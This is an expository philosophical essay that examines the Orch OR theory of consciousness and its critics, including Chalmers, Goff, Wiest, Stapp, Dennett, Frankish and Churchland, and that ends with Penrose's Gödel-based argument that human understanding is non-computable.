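Their position is neutral monism, the view that mind and matter both come from something that is neither. They identify this neutral reality with the geometry of space-time at the smallest scale and suppose that it contains precursors of experience. They call collapse the "psycho-physical bridge" because it connects this geometry to the brain. They place the precursors in the geometry because they think nothing else exists at the most basic level. This argument works only for someone who already believes that experience must come from the smallest ingredients of the world.

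Hameroff and Powell also ask what else would be conscious. They estimate that a lone electron would have to stay in superposition for about ten million years (the 2014 review gives a much shorter time) to have one very dull moment of awareness. Ten million superposed electrons in a diamond would need about a year. Neutron stars might have huge superpositions that collapse quickly, producing brief, intense experiences without thought, because nothing in the star organises them. The physicist Paola Zizzi applied the formula to the early universe and conjectured that its first rapid expansion ended in a cosmic conscious moment, the "Big Wow".

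A one-kilogram rock in superposition would collapse after about 10⁻¹² seconds. The theory ties the intensity of an experience to E, which equals ħ/t, so the rock's moment would be 25 billion times as intense as a human moment of 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and Powell think rocks are probably not conscious, because tight chemical bonds leave quantum processes little room to influence the whole. But this only explains why rocks rarely or never meet the condition for experience. An isolated speck one micrometre in radius would stay in superposition for about a hundredth of a second, giving it almost twice the E of the human moment. A physicist who prepared such a speck would therefore create an experience more intense than the physicist's own.

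Supporters can avoid this by denying that the speck has a full experience. The 2014 review calls collapses without orchestration merely "proto-conscious", and *Conscious active inference II*, a review from 2025, uses the same word for collapses in non-living matter. On this account, living things evolved structures that integrate many microscopic processes into experiences like ours. Hameroff and Penrose do not say how the intensity rule would then apply. Perhaps E measures the intensity of something not yet felt, but it is hard to know what that would mean.

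Panpsychism holds that basic things have experiences, while panprotopsychism holds that they have only the ingredients of experience. Panprotopsychism avoids the claim that electrons feel, but it relies on a property that nobody has ever encountered. Piet Hut and Roger Shepard suggested thinking of it as a property X that stands to consciousness as time stands to motion. Time, together with space, makes motion possible without itself being a small amount of motion.

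### Chalmers's response in 1997

Chalmers criticized quantum theories in 1995, before he had seen Hameroff and Penrose's joint paper. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), he replied to 26 commentaries, including theirs. Their previous work had given him the impression that they wanted to explain consciousness wholly through quantum activity in microtubules. The new paper, he wrote, made clear that they took consciousness as fundamental.

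He had aimed his criticism mostly at theories that offered physics as a reductive explanation of experience. He now wrote that proposals taking experience as basic "are not subject to the same sort of criticism" and cannot be ruled out in advance. He did not formally retract his criticism. He still objected to reductive theories, but accepted that Hameroff and Penrose had not proposed one.

On Chalmers's new reading, Orch OR is a psychophysical theory in which certain collapses are each associated with a simple event of experience. He called it "intriguing and ambitious" but found the details "a little sketchy", because after the first postulate Hameroff and Penrose wrote mostly about the physics of collapse and how it works in microtubules. He wanted them to state the psychophysical laws precisely and explain how billions of microscopic events could yield one complex consciousness. He also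 remained "cautious" because it was not clear to him that neurons need quantum mechanics to process information, and he found it hard to see how structure at the quantum level corresponds to the structure of experience.

In the same paper, Chalmers wrote that a finished theory would let a researcher apply its laws to the physical facts about a system and derive a precise description of the system's experiences. No theory could do this then, and Orch OR still can't. It has a rule for when an experience occurs, which is unusual and valuable, and a proposal about how intense the experience is, but no rule for whether the experience is the taste of tea or the sight of a red spot.

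Chalmers's request about the billions of events applies to some versions of the theory more than others. In the version with 25-millisecond moments, 20 billion tubulins take part in a single collapse, so one moment of consciousness is one event and there is nothing to combine. Two other versions need an explanation of how separate events become one experience. Hameroff and Powell suggest that each of the 40 or so collapses a second carries one component of a visual scene, such as colour, shape or motion, and that 10 to 30 of them make up the scene. In the version with beats, a single conscious moment could span hundreds of thousands of collapses.

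### Can small experiences make a large one?

Philosophers call this the combination problem. William James illustrated it in 1890 with twelve people who each get one word of a sentence. However hard each person thinks of their word, nobody thinks the whole sentence.

In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), the philosopher Philip Goff turned the problem into an argument against panpsychists who accept the zombie argument. These panpsychists agree that the physical facts do not entail experience, so they add tiny experiences to those facts. Goff asks whether the enlarged set of facts entails experience like ours.

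Goff imagines a duplicate of himself in which every particle feels a slight pain. If someone stabs the duplicate, it screams and runs away, but the creature as a whole feels no pain. A panpsychist could answer that slight pains are the wrong ingredients. So Goff imagines a second duplicate, copied from a moment when he is cold and tired and can smell roast beef. One particle in its brain feels cold, another feels tired, another smells beef, and so on for every element of his experience. It still seems coherent to suppose that no single subject in the duplicate feels cold, feels tired and smells beef together.

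Goff explains this with a principle he calls No Summing of Subjects, according to which the existence of some subjects of experience never entails the existence of another one. Objects in space are different, since a table exists whenever its parts exist and are each in place. Goff concludes that panpsychism does not help explain the experiences people actually have, though he does not conclude that it is false.

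A panpsychist could add a basic law by which certain groups of tiny experiences produce a large one. But such a law could just as well link the large experience directly to a state of the brain, making the tiny experiences unnecessary. The reply that Goff has failed to imagine the right ingredients is harder to dismiss, especially when a panprotopsychist makes it. Goff's duplicates contain known feelings such as pain and cold, but nobody knows what proto-experiential properties are, so nobody can conceive in detail of a brain full of them and then check whether a mind is missing. That ignorance protects panprotopsychism from Goff's argument, but it also leaves no positive reason to think that the properties would combine into a mind.

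Goff allows one exception to the conceivability of his duplicates. If a single particle had the whole of his experience, no summing would be necessary. He finds this implausible because one particle has almost no influence on what a person does, and because it would be strange for its experience to mirror the state of the entire body.

Orch OR with 25-millisecond moments resembles this exception without sharing its faults. The whole experience belongs to a collapse spread over thousands of neurons, whose state reflects their inputs and helps determine whether they fire. Chalmers saw a similar appeal in theories where consciousness acts through collapse, because a single event, or a few, might carry a person's whole experience. He added that one may wonder why a single event should have such complex properties.

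However, this escape limits what Hameroff and Penrose can explain with proto-conscious events. If one large collapse carries the taste of tea for the woman in the café, her experience does not consist of the dim experiences of electrons or tubulins. The proto-conscious events elsewhere in the universe make the law look less arbitrary, since they extend it smoothly from small collapses to large ones, but they do not help explain her experience by composing it.

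### Wiest on entanglement and unity

Wiest thinks that quantum physics provides the missing account of combination. He assumes that each moment of experience is a unified whole and that conscious brain states have effects because they are conscious, and he argues that no classical brain could meet both conditions. In classical physics, everything results from small parts affecting their immediate neighbours. A tornado has no effects beyond those of its air molecules, so for Wiest it exists as a single object only in our descriptions. The same would hold for any pattern of activity across a classical brain, so nothing in such a brain would correspond to a unified experience.

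Entangled systems are different, and a pair of electrons shows how. Take the two states

(up, down) + (down, up)

(up, down) − (down, up)

where the first word in each bracket gives the first electron's spin and the second word gives the second's. Any test on one electron alone gives each reading half the time, in either state. With vertical detectors on both electrons, the readings are always opposite, again in either state. But with both detectors turned on their sides, the electrons in the "plus" state always agree and those in the "minus" state always disagree. A complete list of facts about each electron separately would therefore leave out a fact about the pair. Wiest is right that quantum mechanics contains wholes of this kind.

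His claim about classical physics is more doubtful. A tornado flattens houses even though its molecules do the flattening and a description could leave the tornado out. The physicist Max Tegmark made a related point about how a brain binds separate features into one percept. A guitar string's vibration is spread out in space, but it can be described as a single quantity after a simple change of variables. Tegmark thought that thoughts might be similarly spread-out patterns in a classical brain, and he saw no binding problem.

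Wiest answers that the wave can always be described in terms of its local parts, so it is one thing only for an observer. That is a fair reply if unified experience needs a whole that no description can break up, but that premise is in dispute. Someone might instead hold that a percept is unified when the brain can use information about colour and shape together in speech and action, and classical mechanisms can do that.

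It is also unclear whether entanglement binds features together. Suppose one group of tubulins represents colour and another represents shape. The superposition "red and round" + "green and square" is entangled, because neither group has a complete state of its own. The state "red and round" is not entangled, because one group is in the "red" state and the other is in the "round" state. So when the woman sees an unambiguous red ball, the two groups could be entangled only if the superposition included some alternative to the red ball that her brain then discards. Once the collapse has selected "red and round", the two groups are no longer entangled.

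Wiest anticipates part of this. He notes that collapse does not remove all quantum effects, because a state that is definite in one respect is still a superposition in others. He also thinks each collapse sets up a new pattern of entanglement. But the entanglement that survives would have to involve something other than the definite states that represent red and round. His better answer is that the collapse provides the unity, because all the features become definite in one event. For a related reason, he denies that every entangled state is conscious. He writes that until collapse, quantum dynamics are as local as classical dynamics, and the whole shows itself physically only when it collapses.

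This gives collapse a clear role, but it is hard to reconcile with the evolutionary advantages that Wiest attributes to a quantum brain. He cites quantum models of memory that can store exponentially more patterns than comparable classical networks, and a quantum model of how the eyes track a moving target. Quantum computers gain their advantages mainly while alternatives are in superposition and can reinforce or cancel one another. On Wiest's account, this phase comes before the conscious moment. Collapse delivers the result, which the brain needs, but most of the useful computation would happen without experience.

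Wiest also has to explain why there are separate subjects. Entanglement spreads easily, and on some interpretations it takes in the whole universe, so one might expect a single subject the size of the universe. He proposes that brains organise their entanglements so that the irrelevant ones cancel, but decoherence spreads entanglement among more and more particles rather than cancelling it. In Orch OR, the isolation of the microtubules, together with a collapse that covers only one brain's superposition, would have to separate one person's experience from another's. If microtubules are isolated in this way, the account has the considerable merit that it could in principle predict when subjects divide or fuse, for instance after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain.

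The remaining problem is to explain the character of experience. Wiest predicts that the structure of entanglement in a brain will match the contents of consciousness. Ma and Wang, in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, call this an important step but think it depends on substantial metaphysical postulates and leaves fine-grained qualities and feelings largely unexplained. A pattern of entanglement can show how closely the representations of colour and shape are linked, but not why the woman sees that red rather than some other colour.

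### Why fire hurts

In the title, Wiest also promises a solution to the problem of epiphenomenalism. If the physical state of a brain fully determines what it does, experience seems to have no effects. It would then be a mystery how experience evolved and why it seems to guide us well, as when pain prompts us to take a hand out of the fire.

In Wiest's model, the mental property neither influences physical properties nor is influenced by them. He argues that large collapses have physical powers that no classical process has, and that a basic law ties those collapses to unified experiences. Natural selection can therefore favour organisms that produce such collapses, and experience comes with them. Under this law, a zombie is as impossible as a physical object without a position. Wiest grants that zombies may still be conceivable, but he considers this a less fundamental problem that stems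 from incomplete knowledge.

This explains how conscious organisms could evolve, provided the law holds, but defenders of epiphenomenalism say much the same thing. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982 that polar bears evolved heavy coats because warm coats are heavy, even though the weight itself doesn't help them. He thought that experiences could have evolved in the same way, as unavoidable by-products of useful brain processes. In Wiest's account, selection likewise favours collapse, and experience comes with it without adding any benefit of its own.

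Wiest objects that a classical theory makes it a massive coincidence that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good, but his own law leaves that coincidence in place. In a world with the same collapses but a different psychophysical law, burns could feel delightful. People there would snatch their hands from the fire just as fast, because the physical properties of the collapse alone would cause the movement. Wiest's law matches the unity of an experience to the unity of a collapse, and a delightful burn could be just as unified as a painful one.

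Chalmers preferred another way to give experience a causal role. He took from Bertrand Russell the idea that experiences or proto-experiences are the inner natures of properties such as mass and charge. The equations of physics would stay the same, but experience would be part of what does the causing rather than a by-product of physical events. Wiest includes a similar view among the readings his argument allows.

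Russell's idea has no particular connection with collapse, however, and would work equally well in de Broglie and Bohm's theory, where the wave function never collapses. It also brings back the combination problem, since a person's experience would have to come from the inner natures of a vast number of particles.

### Consciousness as a cause of collapse

Theories in which consciousness causes or guides collapse give consciousness a more ordinary causal role. They rely on the fact that, in textbook quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation does not determine when a collapse happens or which outcome follows.

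In Stapp's theory, the mind influences the brain through the timing of its questions. A person's mind puts a yes-or-no question to the brain, such as whether it is in the state for ordering tea, and nature answers with the probabilities given by the Born rule. The mind does not choose the answer, but it can repeat the question quickly. Suppose that, left alone, a quantum state would turn steadily from "tea" into "coffee" over one second. If someone checks it ten times during that second, the chance that every check finds "tea" is about 78 per cent. With a hundred checks it is about 98 per cent. Each check that finds "tea" returns the state to its starting point, so it has little time to change before the next one. Stapp suggests that sustained attention holds a plan of action in place in this way. Chalmers and McQueen's simplest theory fails because of the same effect.

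In 1997 Chalmers described Stapp's work as perhaps the most sophisticated theory of its kind, but he noted that it was one-sided. A complete theory needs laws for how experience affects matter and laws for which matter has which experiences. Stapp had said a good deal about the first and rather little about the second. The obvious physical sign of an experience in his theory is the collapse it causes, but this cannot be the criterion for having an experience, because the experience must already exist to cause the collapse. Stapp had suggested elsewhere that experience accompanies "top-level processes" in the brain, but his account of collapse would be compatible with almost any other answer.

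Chalmers and McQueen used integrated information theory to fill this gap. They then had to decide which feature of consciousness resists superposition. A single number for the amount of consciousness seemed insufficient to them because the states "seeing red" and "seeing green" might have the same amount, and a superposition of the two would then never collapse. They proposed using several measures at once, including some that capture the kind of experience.

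In *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2021), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the two amounts would be exactly equal only if the two brain states were perfectly symmetrical, and biological brains are not. The collapse law could act on any difference between the amounts. An artificial network might be perfectly symmetrical, but a natural theory, such as integrated information theory, would assign the same experience to both of its states, so there would be no superposition of different experiences. Kent's criticism supports a simpler law, as long as the differences in real brains are large enough to cause collapse quickly. It concerns which number the law should use and does not address why anything has experience.

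*On the causal efficacy of qualia* suggests that experience guides quantum outcomes, an idea that would address the fire example better than Wiest's law does. If the painfulness of a burn made some quantum outcomes in the brain more likely, and those outcomes moved the hand, a burn that felt delightful would have different effects, and natural selection could favour burns feeling painful.

All these theories still take the existence of experience for granted, and even the causal role they give it may not be secure. Chalmers discussed the "psychon", an imagined unit of mind that acts on the brain. One could describe everything a psychon does to neurons without mentioning that it feels like anything. Likewise, replacing "consciousness" with "integrated information" in Chalmers and McQueen's law would leave every prediction unchanged. To keep experience as the cause, defenders have to add that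 the integrated information, or whatever does the causing, is in itself experiential. Chalmers found this addition perfectly reasonable, but he also saw that Russell makes the same move without needing a gap in physics for experience to fill.

In Orch OR, consciousness depends on collapse, yet Hameroff also wants conscious choice to influence the outcome of a collapse. If the collapse is the experience, the experience does not exist beforehand and cannot influence the outcome. Perhaps the experience is the selection of the outcome, seen from inside. In that case, consciousness does not cause the outcome in the way Stapp has in mind.

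### The price of a basic law

Treating experience as basic answers the explanatory-gap objection by giving up on explaining why a collapse comes with a feeling. The link between them becomes a basic law of nature, and we do not expect basic laws to have further explanations. If Chalmers is right that an unexplained identity amounts to a basic law, it makes little difference here whether a collapse is an experience or only accompanies one.

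Wiest defends the addition by pointing to electric charge, quantum spin and the "colour" of quarks, which physicists added to their theories when they needed to. The comparison only partly holds, because physicists accepted those properties for their help in predicting how things behave, and Wiest's mental property adds nothing to what the physical properties already predict about movement. Chalmers had a better defence, which is that experience itself needs explaining and is not postulated to explain something else. But that defence covers the woman's taste of tea and not the proto-experience of a neutron star, for which there is no evidence apart from the theory.

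Treating experience as basic also does not favour collapse over its rivals. Baars suggested to Chalmers that the conscious experience of whatever is in the global workspace could simply be a brute fact. Chalmers replied that this would be a basic principle in addition to the facts about processing. A supporter of the workspace theory can accept that and be no worse off than Hameroff and Penrose. Chalmers was inclined to connect experience with information, because the closest correspondences he could find between experience and the brain were in their information structures.

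Collapse does have one advantage as the subject of a basic law: it is all-or-nothing, and Penrose's threshold for it involves only mass, distance and gravity. Chalmers thought fundamental laws about complex forms of organisation would be as odd as fundamental laws about telephones. A global workspace is a complex form of organisation, and whether a brain has one is a matter of degree.

This advantage is hard to keep. If the law covers every collapse at the threshold, the isolated speck has a more intense moment of experience than any ordinary human one. Hameroff and Penrose can exclude the speck by requiring orchestration, but then the law is again about a complex form of organisation. If orchestration only determines which collapses count as thought, the speck still has its moment, and they need to explain what a proto-conscious moment is.

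## Physicalist views that need no quantum collapse

Many physicalists think that Orch OR and the explanatory-gap objection both start from the mistaken assumption that ordinary brain activity could not account for experience. Some deny that there is anything to explain beyond what the brain does. Others accept a gap in our understanding but hold that experience is itself a physical process, so nothing has to produce it.

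### Subtracting the functions

Dennett denied the gap in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), a reply to Chalmers. He examined his own experience and listed what he thought needed explaining. According to Chalmers, the list included feelings of foreboding, fantasies, delight and dismay, and the ability to be moved to tears. Dennett regarded all of these as reactions and abilities, which neuroscientists can hope to explain, and he thought experience contained nothing more.

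The woman in the café could try this with the taste of her tea. She would have to take away her recognition that it is tea, her wish for another sip, the memories it brings back, her ability to tell it from coffee and her readiness to say that she likes it. Dennett claims that no taste would then remain, and that a complete account of why she believes and says she has experiences would be a complete account of her experience.

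Chalmers answers that Dennett's list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field itself and the way an emotion feels. He also objects to the subtraction argument with an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Every colour has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Without its hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but colour is still more than hue. Likewise, an experience might be impossible without its functions and still be more than those functions.

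Dennett had also asked for independent evidence that experience exists, but for Chalmers experience is the thing to be explained, not a hypothesis. He thinks Dennett looks at himself as an outside observer would, finds only reactions and abilities, and so denies the experience that a theory of consciousness was supposed to explain.

Chalmers concedes that his arguments take the existence of experience for granted. He cites informal surveys, some at Dennett's university, in which most people thought that something besides the functions needed explaining. These results may put the burden of argument on Dennett, who admitted that his view was counterintuitive, but they do not show that he is wrong. According to Chalmers, the more sophisticated arguments on Dennett's side point to the difficulties of accepting experience as a further phenomenon. For example, it is hard to say what the painfulness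 of a burn contributes when the neurons already explain why the hand moves.

In a review of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Dennett (1989) argued that Penrose had not shown that human abilities require new physics. Penrose had reasoned that mathematicians must be doing something non-algorithmic, because they are very good at recognising mathematical truths although no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise them. Dennett compared this with chess. Probably no practical algorithm guarantees checkmate, because the possible lines of play outnumber the atoms in the universe, yet programs that consider only some of those lines beat almost everyone. He suggested that the brain might similarly run a fallible algorithm for staying alive that happens to be very good at mathematics. This reply depends on mathematical insight being fallible, which is part of the dispute over Gödel's theorem.

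Dennett fully agreed with Penrose's guess that we impose a temporal order on our perceptions to make sense of them, but he saw no need for quantum gravity. Some events happen faster than signals can travel around the brain, so the brain needs a way to work out their order. Dennett's account of the coloured spots illustrates how it could do this without receiving anything from the future.

### The impossible triangle

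The philosopher Keith Frankish defends a closely related view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). Illusionists agree that our experiences seem to have a felt quality that no physical description captures, but deny that they really have it. Frankish suggests that the brain monitors its own states and misrepresents them, so that a complicated pattern of activity seems to be a simple, private quality. Illusionism then replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining how this impression arises.

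The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has offered an analogy based on a drawing that Penrose and his father Lionel published in 1958. It shows a triangle whose three bars could not fit together in space. A wooden object with a gap in it can look just like the drawing from one position. The object's shape and the viewer's position explain the appearance, so it would be a mistake to ask how an impossible triangle can exist. Illusionists think it is a similar mistake to ask how a collapse, or a neuron, produces a felt quality.

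One objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, since seeing the false triangle feels like something. Frankish replies that the brain only has to represent its states as having the quality, and representing is a function. Chalmers's 2018 version of the objection is that strong illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. An illusionist can answer that people are in states that make them wince and seek relief, and are wrong only about an extra quality they attribute to those states. Neither argument is likely to persuade someone who rejects its premises. Chalmers has nevertheless said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

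He thinks everyone should want to know why people say they are conscious, whether or not they are right. Orch OR's answer would have to depend on its unfinished account of how tubulin states affect the firing of neurons, in this case those that control speech.

### Earning an identity

Identity theorists accept that the woman's taste of tea is real, and that a description of her neurons might never make it obvious why she has it. They say this is because we have two ways of thinking about one thing. In *Brain-Wise*, Churchland (2002) develops a detailed example from colour vision.

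The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The cones send signals to three types of cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the cortex. One type compares medium with long wavelengths (green against red), another compares short wavelengths with the other two (blue against yellow), and the third compares the brightness of one spot with that of the whole scene.

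As a made-up example, suppose light from a banana drives the long, medium and short cones at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of their maximum. The green-against-red cell registers 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The blue-against-yellow cell subtracts the average of the long and medium signals from the short one and registers 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75, which is strongly yellow. These two numbers and a third for brightness locate the colour in a three-dimensional space.

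The three types of cell share cones, so some combinations of activity levels cannot occur, and the possible points fill an irregular solid. Albert Munsell, who devised a widely used colour classification system, had arrived at a solid of roughly the same shape by asking people which coloured chips looked alike. In both solids, yellow bulges outwards and up towards white. Churchland points out that we should expect this match if the experience of a colour is the triplet of activity levels, and that it would otherwise be a coincidence. Scientists identified temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules for similar reasons.

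The uneven shape is also a problem for an old thought experiment, in which one person sees blue wherever another sees yellow and nobody can tell. People distinguish finer differences among greens and yellows than among blues. Someone with the two regions swapped would be unusually good at telling blues apart and unusually bad at telling yellows apart, so a simple test would reveal the swap. A dualist can imagine changing those abilities too, but Churchland doubts that the result would still be the same family of colours. She grants that the identity is too simple as it stands, because the triplets might persist under anaesthesia and so be only one part of what a person needs to see colour.

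Two of Chalmers's critics, Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, infer more generally from the correlations between experience and physical processes that the two are identical. Clark thinks the explanatory gap appears only because people ask how experience "arises from" the brain, as if the two were distinct. Chalmers answers that one can ask why certain physical systems are conscious without assuming this distinction.

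He also demands "no identification without explanation". Biologists met this demand when they identified genes with DNA. According to Chalmers, the original identity theorists, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, understood this in the 1950s. They proposed that having an orange sensation means being in the sort of state that orange things cause. Scientists could then find out which brain state that is, and the identity would follow. Chalmers objects that this definition leaves out the feel of orange, as Dennett's account does.

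### If collapse simply is experience

Hameroff and Penrose could be identity theorists too. When they write as if a collapse simply is an experience, they can say that nothing is left to explain.

But someone who identifies experience with neural firing, or with any other process, can say the same, so the reply gives no reason to choose collapse. Place and Smart's definition does not favour collapse either. If tasting tea is the state that tea causes and that leads the woman to say "tea", that state could turn out to be a collapse, a pattern of firing or something else.

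The choice has to depend on which process matches experience in detail, and the colour example sets a demanding standard. Hameroff and Penrose match collapse with the unity of a conscious moment, and they choose its duration to fit a brain rhythm. They do not say which property of a collapse corresponds to hue, or why yellow should bulge towards white. Microtubules might inherit this structure from their synaptic inputs, but the neurons would then explain it, and collapse would add nothing to the explanation.

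### Grush and Churchland's gaps

In 1995 Rick Grush and Churchland published *Gaps in Penrose's Toilings*, a direct attack on the argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. They made four main points:

1. Gödel's theorem does not show that human thought is non-algorithmic.
2. Penrose's path from quantum gravity to consciousness is speculative at every stage. Non-algorithmic gravitational effects may not exist. If they do, they may not involve microtubules, and if they involve microtubules, they may have nothing to do with consciousness.
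3. Calcium and sodium ions are almost certainly present in the hollow core of a microtubule, where they would disrupt the quantum effects that Penrose needs.
4. Physiological evidence suggests that consciousness does not depend directly on microtubules. Colchicine, a drug used for gout, breaks microtubules down, but patients who take it remain conscious.

In *What gaps?*, Penrose and Hameroff divided the reply between them. Penrose took the logic and the physics, and mostly pointed to passages in *Shadows of the Mind* where he had already discussed the objections. That was fair for Gödel's theorem, which the book covers at length. It is a weaker answer to the second point, because a long discussion does not make a step less speculative. Even if each of the three stages had a 50% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole path would have only one chance in eight.

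The importance of the third point depended on the version of the theory. In 1994 Penrose suggested that ordered water inside the microtubule might help preserve quantum coherence, so ions there mattered a good deal. Later versions place the quantum states in the tubulin of the microtubule wall, which makes the contents of the core less important. In either case, it was still an open question whether such states could survive in a warm cell.

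Hameroff answered the biological points and accused Grush and Churchland of seriously misunderstanding colchicine. Very little of the drug enters the brain, and it acts mainly on microtubules that are being built and dismantled, whereas those in mature neurons are mostly stable. It can impair learning when experimenters deliver it directly to the brains of animals. This seems a good answer to the argument from gout patients. But the learning experiments do not support Orch OR, because neurons use microtubules to transport proteins, and a neuron whose transport system is failing would work badly whether or not Orch OR is true.

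### Neuralism

Churchland extended the attack in *Brainshy*, which rejects three "non-neural" approaches: Chalmers's proposal that information is fundamental, the philosopher John Searle's view of consciousness as an intrinsic property of the brain, and Orch OR. Hameroff's *More neural than thou* replies and calls her position "neuralism". He describes it as the view that the firing patterns of neural networks, triggered by chemical signals from axons to dendrites, will completely explain conscious experience.

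*Quantum computing in microtubules* (Hameroff, 1997) lists features of the brain that Hameroff thinks such accounts overlook, including the probabilistic release of neurotransmitters, processing within dendrites, gap junctions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the apparent randomness of reaction times and the microtubules themselves. The list is useful, but a neuroscientist could add every item to a classical model of the brain. Churchland's position is also broader than the one Hameroff describes. In *Brain-Wise* she expects explanations to proceed in steps through many levels, from whole systems and networks down to dendritic spines, protein channels and single molecules. Microtubules could have a place among these levels, though she doubts that quantum coherence in them explains anything.

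Churchland would rather wait for neuroscience to explain awareness, though she does not think it is close to an answer. In her 1996 debate with Hameroff and Penrose, she wrote that neuroscientists also lacked a real explanation of how someone recalls the punch line of a joke, or how typing becomes automatic. She says the same of walking, climbing trees and pole vaulting in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (Churchland, 1995). So she sees no reason to single out awareness as uniquely mysterious.

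Churchland also argues that people are bad at judging in advance which problems are hard. Learning what stars are made of once seemed hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample, until astronomers found that each element leaves its own pattern in the light. Many biologists thought they had to work out how proteins fold before they could explain how parents pass on traits. But the discovery of DNA's structure solved the problem of inheritance in 1953, and protein folding was still unsolved when Churchland wrote in 2002.

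Chalmers replies that his argument rests on what a mechanism can explain, not on ignorance of the mechanisms. If he is right, the examples of stars and DNA do not answer his argument, because in both cases everyone could recognise what would count as a solution.

Churchland's historical example could also support Hameroff, because biologists had dismissed DNA as too simple to carry heredity, and neuroscientists might be making the same mistake about microtubules. She allows for this, since she praised Hameroff and Penrose's boldness and wrote that their theory "needs work", not that it was certainly wrong. She asks of any new theory whether it has hard evidence, whether anyone can test it and whether it would explain what it is meant to explain. In her view, Orch OR did badly on all three, and worst on the last.

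### Why a choice feels uncaused

All these physicalists can explain why the woman feels that nothing made her order tea, without supposing that anything in her brain was undetermined. According to Churchland, introspection cannot reveal that a desire is a cause, just as the brain cannot sense that its blood pressure is 110 over 85. The woman is aware of wanting tea, but not of how the wanting leads to the order, so the order seems to come from nowhere.

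People also misidentify the causes of their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Churchland uses the case to show that a choice can feel entirely one's own even when an unnoticed cause affects it.

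The woman's order may also feel open because she could not have predicted it. Churchland replies that unpredictable events can still have causes. Nobody can forecast the path of a banknote dropped from the Eiffel Tower, but air currents cause every turn. She estimates that a brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses that can change within milliseconds, far too many to measure and compute in time to predict its behavior.

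For Dennett and Frankish, an account of this kind is complete once it explains why the woman believes and says that she chose freely. An identity theorist would add that the feeling of deciding is a particular brain process. Experiments offer some guidance about where to look for it. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients awake during brain surgery. The patients reported wanting to move, and with a stronger current some believed they had moved, though their muscles had not been active. Stimulating an area further forward made patients move without knowing it.

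Hameroff could accept these results, since a current that makes neurons fire might also affect their microtubules. But neither the results nor the woman's conviction that nothing forced her supports collapse over neural firing. If she cannot detect by introspection what settled the choice, she would feel the same whether it was a collapse, a computer chip like Anna's or ordinary neural firing.

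## Whether human understanding is non-computable

If the woman in the café cannot tell by introspection whether a collapse or an ordinary computation determined her order, the case for something non-computable in her brain needs another basis, which Penrose finds in mathematics. Nobody has observed a non-computable process in a neuron or anywhere else in nature, so this part of Orch OR depends on what Kurt Gödel's theorem implies about people who understand it.

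### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. No such system can prove or disprove every statement about whole numbers.

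For a system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to the claim that F cannot prove G(F). If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and so G(F) is true. F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

Penrose often uses a version about computer programs, which is easier to follow. Suppose F is an algorithm for certifying that programs run forever. Given the number of a program and an input, F searches for a proof that the program never halts on that input, and stops if it finds one. Suppose also that F is sound, meaning it never certifies a program that halts.

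If we always give F the same number twice, it examines program n running on input n. This procedure takes only one number, so it is one of the numbered programs, say program k. When program k runs on input k, F searches for a proof that program k never halts on input k. If F found one, it would stop, which means program k would halt. F is sound, so this cannot happen. Program k therefore runs forever on input k, but F can never certify that it does.

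### From the theorem to the mind

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines. Penrose had reached a similar view as a graduate student in Cambridge, where he sat in on a logic course in 1952–53. By his own account, he had previously been close to thinking of the mind as a computer, and had worried that Gödel had put some truths beyond human reason. He was delighted to learn that anyone who trusts a system of rules can use the theorem to go beyond it. His inference runs as follows:

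1. Suppose an algorithm F captures every method by which mathematicians can, in principle, establish that a program never halts.
2. Their methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Anyone who knows that F is sound can work out that program k never halts.
4. F cannot establish this.
5. So mathematicians can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Step 3 requires mathematicians to know that F is sound. Without that knowledge, they can prove only that if F is sound, program k never halts, and F could prove this too. Penrose therefore concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentaries on *Shadows of the Mind*, noted that none of them disputed this conclusion. The disagreement is about whether a brain could run a sound algorithm that nobody can recognise as sound.

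### An algorithm too complicated to check

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, one of the nine commentaries, Chalmers (1995) grants that human mathematical reasoning is sound at bottom. But he argues that the algorithm behind it, F, might be as complex as the brain, so there is no reason to expect people to see that F is sound, or to discover by introspection which algorithm they are. Brain scans might reveal F, but this would not help Penrose, because the scans would be information from outside F, and there is no contradiction in people learning from outside information that F is sound.

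Penrose had replied in *Shadows of the Mind* that F must consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians could hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain would look nothing like a list of axioms. It would take in a statement, process it and produce "yes" or "no". One can always construct axioms and rules that give the same results, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

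Penrose had argued that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules, because they can reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious. The philosopher Butterfield replied, in a 1990 commentary on *The Emperor's New Mind*, that mathematics can have these standards even if the process by which a brain meets them is too complicated to survey.

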